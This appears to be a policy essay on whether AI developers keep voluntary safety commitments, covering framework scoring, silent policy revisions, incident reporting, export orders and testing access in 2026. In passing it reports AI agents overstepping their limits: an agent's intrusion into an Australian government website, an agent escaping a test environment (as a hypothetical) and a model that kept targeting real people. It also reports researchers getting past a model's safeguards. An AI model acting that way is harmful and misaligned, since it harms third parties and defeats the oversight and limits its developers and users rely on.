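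Some companies published their frameworks late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that counts of the missing frameworks range from six to eight because IBM and Samsung published other kinds of documents. The remaining six companies, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, had published neither kind of document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

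All five American frontier developers published frameworks, so supporters of soft law can fairly say that the Seoul text worked on most of the companies that mattered. It had no such effect on DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral had still not published a full framework when evidence collection ended in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral signed the Paris Declaration five months later, and nobody required it to keep its earlier promise first.

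A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The criteria are deliberately ambitious for such a young industry, but a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. The researchers work for the non-profit SaferAI and disclose that it helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework.

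Companies promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of the frameworks. In these, a company promises to take a set precaution if a model reaches a dangerous capability. An outsider can check such a promise only if the condition is measurable.

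xAI's framework went from measurable to vague. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although it had committed to sharing its results. The thresholds were only in a draft, so xAI did not formally break a promise by removing them. But this is roughly what sceptics would predict.

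### The 2026 company ranking

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Companies did much better at sharing information than at planning for the most serious risks. No company scored higher than Anthropic in either category, and it got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for planning. This gap fits the prediction that companies will publish information more readily than they will change how they develop models. However, nobody yet knows how to write an adequate plan for these risks, so no company could have earned a good grade for planning.

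The index partly measures agreement with the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the method does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so they may not have received marks for practices they do not publicise.

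| Assessment | What it scored | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of meeting the White House commitments, 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project | Seoul pledge at the deadline, 16 companies | Anthropic, B- | Not reported | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of 12 published frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
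| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | Median D- | Mistral, F |

OpenAI's 83 percent and Anthropic's 34 percent come from different tests, so they do not show that OpenAI is much safer. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable evidence of a promised action, while the SaferAI team compared promises with the standards of the nuclear industry. OpenAI scored 33 percent on the SaferAI test. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 practices that the British government had described, the best score was 82 percent. An international body that wants to know whether developers comply would therefore have to decide how to measure compliance before it asked them for anything.

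All of these assessments rely heavily on what companies choose to say about themselves. The answers to the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire are also self-reported, and they are unaudited. They make companies easier to compare but provide little evidence of their conduct.

### How promises change after publication

A company can rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks. It counted a change as material if the change altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what happens after a failed test. Three quarters of the changes it traced weakened or removed a commitment.

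Companies often did not mention these changes. Zhu counted a material change as disclosed only if the company's own account of the revision showed that the commitment had changed and in which direction. By this test, companies did not disclose 64 percent of the changes, including 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. The overall figure fell to 30 percent under a looser test that also accepted vague references to the right group of commitments.

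Small changes of wording can substantially weaken a commitment. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by a measurable example, a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little to the risk from competitors' models.

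Zhu's figures need some caution because his paper is a preprint and he was the only human coder. He used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding, although Anthropic's own policy is in the sample. He ran the coding three more times with the same model and got similar answers, but a model can make the same mistake every time. A weaker document also doesn't always mean weaker practice, since a company may stop describing something it still does.

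An international body could address unannounced policy changes with a simple request that every developer publish a marked-up copy showing all revisions, as Anthropic has done for its main policy since version 2.2. Developers would remain free to weaken their promises, but governments would not have to compare two long documents line by line to find out.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

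Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on and set the pace. It promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for its safety work. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened their frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers said that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* blames investors, arguing that a company needs their money to stay at the frontier and must therefore behave more and more like any other business, whatever its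 founders wanted.

The old pledge was weaker than its reputation suggested. It already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the reasoning that doing so would add little to the total risk. The 2026 version made this dependence on competitors much more explicit. Even so, Anthropic had an unusually detailed policy and a better record than most developers of explaining changes to it, and it still removed its most demanding promise when it judged that the promise no longer made sense. Outsiders could read its reasons, but nobody had a right to object.

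This is the sceptics' best evidence, and it supports the argument that a developer may prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown in June 2026, their condition, according to the Future of Life Institute, was that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. Amodei's promise to the Security Council in September likewise left Anthropic to decide how much slowing down was necessary.

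### Disclosure after the 2026 incidents

Reporting an accident is much less of a burden on a developer than pausing, but it can be embarrassing. About three months passed between an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website and the prime minister's public statement about it. To judge whether OpenAI broke a promise, one would also need to know when the company discovered what its agent had done and when it told the Australian government.

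A breach would be hard to show even with those dates, because the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts encourage companies to share information about risks but set no deadline for reporting an incident. The later Paris Declaration sets no deadline either.

OpenAI had promised less than some of its competitors about sharing safety information. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the frameworks in force in 2025 and gave Anthropic and G42 90 percent for saying what they would share and with whom. OpenAI got 10 percent because it mentioned working with governments and industry bodies but did not say what it would tell them.

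The attack on Hugging Face in July is a poor test of voluntary reporting because OpenAI could not have kept it secret. The victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and fought it off. A better test would be an incident that only the developer can see, such as an agent that briefly escapes its test environment and does no visible damage. Outsiders can count only the incidents that companies disclose, so a developer that reports ten may be more honest than one that reports none.

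Legal deadlines at least make it possible to tell when a report is late. Under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, a developer should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But California's definition of such an incident is mainly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might well not cover an agent that reads files on a government website.

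### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting binding obligations under the AI Act. The Act requires the companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. A company that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way of showing that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses to sign must show this in some other way.

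OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Developers' duties under the EU's AI Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Google, 3 percent would be more than 10 billion dollars. The same penalties apply to Meta, which did not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice.

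Investigations of large companies under EU law usually take years, so three months of enforcement is too little to judge how well the system works. The period before enforcement is more informative. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. Meta did so although it had rejected the Code, which suggests that the law mattered more than signing the Code. The institute still found that some of the new frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

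California's law has also changed what companies publish. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in which it promises to explain any material update within thirty days. Zhu found that this promise closely follows the statute's wording. Anthropic lists the changes in each new version, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

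California lets each developer write its own framework and can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise promising as little as the statute allows. The European rules give companies less reason to do this because they set minimum duties that a company cannot remove by rewriting its policy. An international text that relied on developers' own promises would need a similar minimum, or the companies that promised most would take the greatest legal risk.

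### Whether soft texts gain force later

Critics made similar complaints about the Paris Declaration. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

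In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the year before but had not told the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its own threshold for doing so. A company can follow its own rule and still fail people if the rule is too lax. A stricter standard written by someone outside OpenAI might have helped.

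The best reply to the critics is that people with power over developers can use a non-binding text as a benchmark. This has already happened with safety frameworks. The first companies published them voluntarily in September 2023, sixteen companies promised them in Seoul in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 both the European Code and Californian law required them. Lawmakers could act quickly partly because they had working examples to copy.

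Lawmakers copied the form of developers' safety frameworks more readily than they set any particular level of safety. California requires a developer to publish its approach to dangerous capabilities but does not specify how much risk is too much. The Seoul promise to set thresholds therefore now has legal force in California, but it is not much more precise.

The best precedents for courts and buyers are still the Shell judgment, which drew on the UN Guiding Principles, and the US State Department's contracts with security companies. People who sue AI companies over suicides linked to chatbots could similarly cite the companies' published commitments as evidence of what a careful developer does. The argument would be stronger if the commitments were more specific.

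An insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that followed a recognised standard, but it would have to know whether the developer followed it and whether developers that follow it have fewer accidents. Published frameworks and voluntary incident reports do not yet provide enough information to establish either.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Companies, especially large American ones, fairly often publish what they promised to publish. They also weaken promises that become burdensome, often without drawing attention to the change. It is much less certain whether non-binding promises have changed how developers train, test and release models, because almost nobody outside the companies can tell what developers would have done otherwise.

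Researchers could study whether a promise affects developers' conduct by comparing what they do before and after making it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, while Google and Meta did not. If the declaration affects conduct, outside evaluators should get more time with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release than they did in 2025 and 2026, and the increase should be larger than at Google and Meta. The signatories may already have been planning to give more access, so researchers would also need to know what was planned before November. Evaluators already know how many days they get, and developers could let them publish the figure.

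To check incident reporting, an independent auditor would need the developer's records of when each incident happened, when an employee or monitoring system first noticed it, and when the company told someone outside. The auditor would also have to sample the logs for incidents the company never reported. Otherwise a developer could achieve a perfect record by reporting only the incidents it had found and handled quickly.

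The most revealing records would show whether a developer delayed a launch, changed the model or went ahead when a safety test failed or remained unfinished shortly before the planned date. Developers could disclose each such case from the past year. If several had accepted long delays that no law required, sceptics who doubt that developers keep non-binding commitments would have to revise their view. A regulator with power to demand documents could collect these records now, and an international body could ask developers to release them voluntarily, with commercial secrets removed.

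## When the home State objects

A developer's home government can stop it from letting foreign testers examine an unreleased model. In 2026 the US government issued a legal order restricting access to Anthropic's newest models, and later reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers. Supporters of the traditional position expect developers to comply with both orders and requests from their home State. People who would rather address developers directly hope a company can still follow much of an international text when its government disapproves.

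### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including some of Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disagreed with the order but accepted that it was legally binding.

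Anthropic later said the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to MLex (2026). The company considered the problem minor because the software flaws in the demonstration it saw were simple and other public models could also find them.

The legal basis was export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

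According to the essay, this was probably not enough. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets an answer but does not receive the model, and Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on the first model's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the question largely unresolved.

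These doubts were of little use to Anthropic in the meantime. A wilful breach of US export controls can lead to 20 years in prison, so a company will normally comply with an order before contesting it. The order also treated organisations incorporated abroad as foreign nationals. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let the institute continue, whatever it had promised the British. This is the clearest evidence for the traditional position, and a contract with an international body would not have changed the outcome.

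Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restriction by letter on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his account of Anthropic's commitments, which included working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. The government thus gave up a legally doubtful order and received a promise of cooperation on later models.

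CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. OpenAI complied, although Altman said he did not like "the government picking the customers".

### Britain's access to new models

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to American organisations only. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

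On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

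On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

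| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release | Anthropic's announcement and a letter from the institute |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for a US review | Two unnamed sources in Politico, and an unnamed British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Inference; Anthropic declined to comment |
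| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph, with no public confirmation from the White House at the time |
| The institute is testing the latest models | Narayan, on the record |

Narayan's statement confirms less than it may seem to, because the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan himself warned that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

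Anthropic's reason for holding Mythos 5.1 back is also uncertain. When the June order ended, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had clearance for American organisations and that the company would coordinate with the government to reach international partners. It said almost the same about Mythos 5.1 two months later, so it may have been following an arrangement from the summer rather than a new request. The institute's early tests of Fable and Astra also do not fit the official's description of a constant policy, unless American officials had finished with those models first.

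The request, as reported, had no legal force of its own. The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates policy, but it has no general power to stop a company from sharing a product, and nobody has reported a second order from Commerce, so the companies could lawfully have refused. But Anthropic had just seen how quickly the government could take its best models off the market. The Greek news site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* relays Politico's account that the companies had to choose between withholding their models from the British and risking the White House's displeasure.

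Supporters of direct address can fairly answer that Anthropic may not have broken any promise. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models", which is less than a right to test every one. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not, so they can accept an international text without their government's signature. However, they promised to support outside evaluation only where "appropriate", which leaves them plenty of room to accommodate another request from Washington.

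How Britain regained access supports the traditional position. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, again citing the Telegraph. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said in his speech that Britain had worked closely with both the US government and the developers "to retain access". If that is right, the developers' willingness was not enough, and the British government had to persuade the US government.

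### The White House Accord

Developers have also made promises to their home government. On 29 September 2026, five days after Politico's report, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements.

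The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and ensures that the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

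The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well.

The Accord is in some respects firmer than the Paris Declaration, which sets no dates and has no signature from Google, Meta or xAI. It also provides for an outside assessment without the qualification "where appropriate". But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the Accord's four layers do not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to a government. The layers also omit the disclosure and shutdown promises made in Paris and the risk thresholds promised in Seoul. According to Business Standard's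 *US AI accord*, the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

None of this prevents OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both the Accord and the Paris Declaration, from keeping both sets of promises. An auditor's report prepared for the board could go into the public repository planned in Paris once sensitive details were removed. Any conflict will probably be over who may see the evidence and when. An international body could reduce this conflict by asking for documents that the Accord already requires companies to produce. The US government would then struggle to argue that the work was unnecessary, though it could still object to foreigners reading the results.

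The Accord may also influence companies that did not sign it. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that have not made them. Supporters of international soft law expect it to work in the same way. The US government seems more hostile to foreign authority over developers than to the idea of telling them its own expectations.

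### When a government helps a company avoid the rules

The United States has offered The Metals Company, a Canadian deep-sea mining company, a way to bypass the International Seabed Authority. The company's subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts with it, but the Authority's members have spent more than a decade negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them.

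In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American statute that lets the government license seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction. Within a week the company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In January 2026 the agency changed its rules so that a company could seek an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The subsidiary promptly filed a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. The agency had not granted a permit at that point.

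The United States has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, so it can deny that it is breaking any duty to the Authority. Many members reply that the ban on unilateral claims binds every State through customary law. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked for an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations, but it could not stop the United States from considering the application.

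The Metals Company joined the international system through subsidiaries, then used another subsidiary to apply outside it. To prevent this, a contract with a frontier AI developer would have to bind the parent company and every affiliate. Even then, a developer whose home State rejected the scheme could decline to sign. OpenAI and Google already train their models under American law, so if the United States rejected the scheme, they would not need a subsidiary abroad to stay outside it.

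Other States still have some influence over the mining company. Members of the Convention may not recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. Switzerland and Japan are both members, and the company's plans depend on a ship from the Swiss-based contractor Allseas and on processing in Japan. If the two States refused to let their companies take part, an American permit would be much less useful.

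### What other governments can do

Frontier developers also depend on foreign customers, and the European Union can already demand documents from developers that sell there and order tests of their models. This power is limited because it depends on sales. When Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone after the June order, there were no European sales of the model left to restrict. Market access gives more leverage when a home State wants its developers to sell abroad but does not want foreigners to inspect their models.

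A good precedent comes from accounting. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors see the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the companies' shares if three years passed without inspections. China agreed to allow them in August 2022, and by December the inspectors reported that they had seen everything they asked for. The companies could not have resolved this alone, because Chinese law restricted what they could hand over, so the threat worked by changing the home State's position.

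Access to a foreign market can even matter more to a company than its home State's law. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, EU law forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total left its Iranian gas project anyway, because American banks were involved in more than 90 percent of Total's financing and it could not risk losing them.

Both examples, however, depended on access to American finance, and the United States is the home State of OpenAI and Anthropic. No group of countries has tried to put similar pressure on an American AI developer against the US government's wishes. Probably only the EU has a large enough market to lead such an attempt, and the United States could respond with tariffs or another export order. Britain would have much less influence alone. A British minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*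 hopes to gain influence for Britain by developing technologies "that no one else can do without", particularly AI hardware, but that would take years.

An agreement between home States would avoid the confrontation. The United States and Britain already had one. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes how their two institutes would test models jointly and share access to them. The agreement evidently did not settle which government could test a model first. A better one would let the home State test first for a fixed period, say two weeks. Partner institutes would then receive the model while there was still time to act on their findings. This would let Washington protect its own systems without making foreign testing useless.

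Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis went further at the G7 in June 2026 and called for an American-led coalition to shape global standards. Such a coalition would suit a developer that does not want to choose between governments. But the US government could still block the coalition's work, and the coalition would do nothing about Chinese models.

### Expectations that need no government's permission

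A home State can block private access more easily than it can block publication. US export rules generally exempt publicly available information, so a developer might need a licence to show a test result privately to a British official but not to publish it. The exemption does not help with results that would show an attacker how to make a weapon, which are often the results foreign governments most need to see.

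Developers can safely publish much useful information, including how long evaluators had with a model and what changed in a safety framework. They could also disclose whether any government had asked them to withhold a model from a tester.

Technology companies have won permission for something similar. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Google, Microsoft and others went to court for the right to publish how many national security demands they received. In January 2014 the government agreed to let them publish the numbers in broad ranges.

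Anthropic published a statement about the June order the day it arrived. In September neither company would comment on the reported request, and the public learned of it from anonymous officials. An international text could ask developers to disclose such requests within a month, unless the law forbids it. A company that complied with a request could still meet this expectation by disclosing it. A government that wanted to keep its request secret would need a legal basis for silencing the company, even if it needed none for the request itself. The expectation would therefore be useful even when developers comply with their governments, which is one of the best arguments for addressing developers directly.

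### Developers based in China

There is no well-documented Chinese equivalent of the dispute over British testing. Chinese developers have taken part in some international safety work, as Zhipu did in Seoul. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their AI agents. Beijing evidently tolerates some openness, but these examples do not show what a company would do if Beijing objected.

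Since 2021 China's Data Security Law has forbidden organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An international incident registry might not count as either, but the uncertainty gives developers good reason to ask for approval before sending it data such as server logs.

The case of the ride-hailing company Didi shows that ignoring even informal advice from regulators can be risky. In 2021, Chinese regulators reportedly urged Didi to postpone its share listing in New York. Didi went ahead, and within days they ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app. The company later left the New York exchange, and regulators fined it about 8 billion yuan (1.2 billion dollars), officially for its handling of data. A Chinese AI developer that received a request like the one reported in Washington would probably take Didi's experience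 into account.

Many Chinese developers, however, release their model weights, so foreign testers can examine those models without asking anyone. The US government's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. Outsiders can therefore learn more about a released Chinese model than about some American ones. They would probably still need Beijing's consent to test models before release or to examine incidents inside the company, so the traditional position is at least as strong for China as for the United States.

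### What would be a fair test

Neither American case shows what a developer does when its government asks it to break a clear promise that it is legally free to keep. In June Anthropic was under a legal order, so its compliance shows little about how it weighs international expectations, and in September there may have been no promise to break.

A fair test would need a developer to make a specific commitment in advance, such as giving the British institute ten working days with every new flagship model before launch. The US government would then have to ask the developer, without ordering it, to withhold a particular model from the institute. If the developer gave the institute its ten days anyway, people who want to address companies directly would have their first strong example. If it waited until after the launch, they would have to accept that such a text works only when the home State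 tolerates it. One case would not settle the question for every company, but it would be better evidence than any of the disputes of 2026.

The next major release from OpenAI or Anthropic could be the test if either company makes such a commitment beforehand. Outsiders would need four dates to judge the result: when the government made its request, when American testers finished, when the British received the model and when customers did. The developer could publish all four without revealing anything about how the model works.
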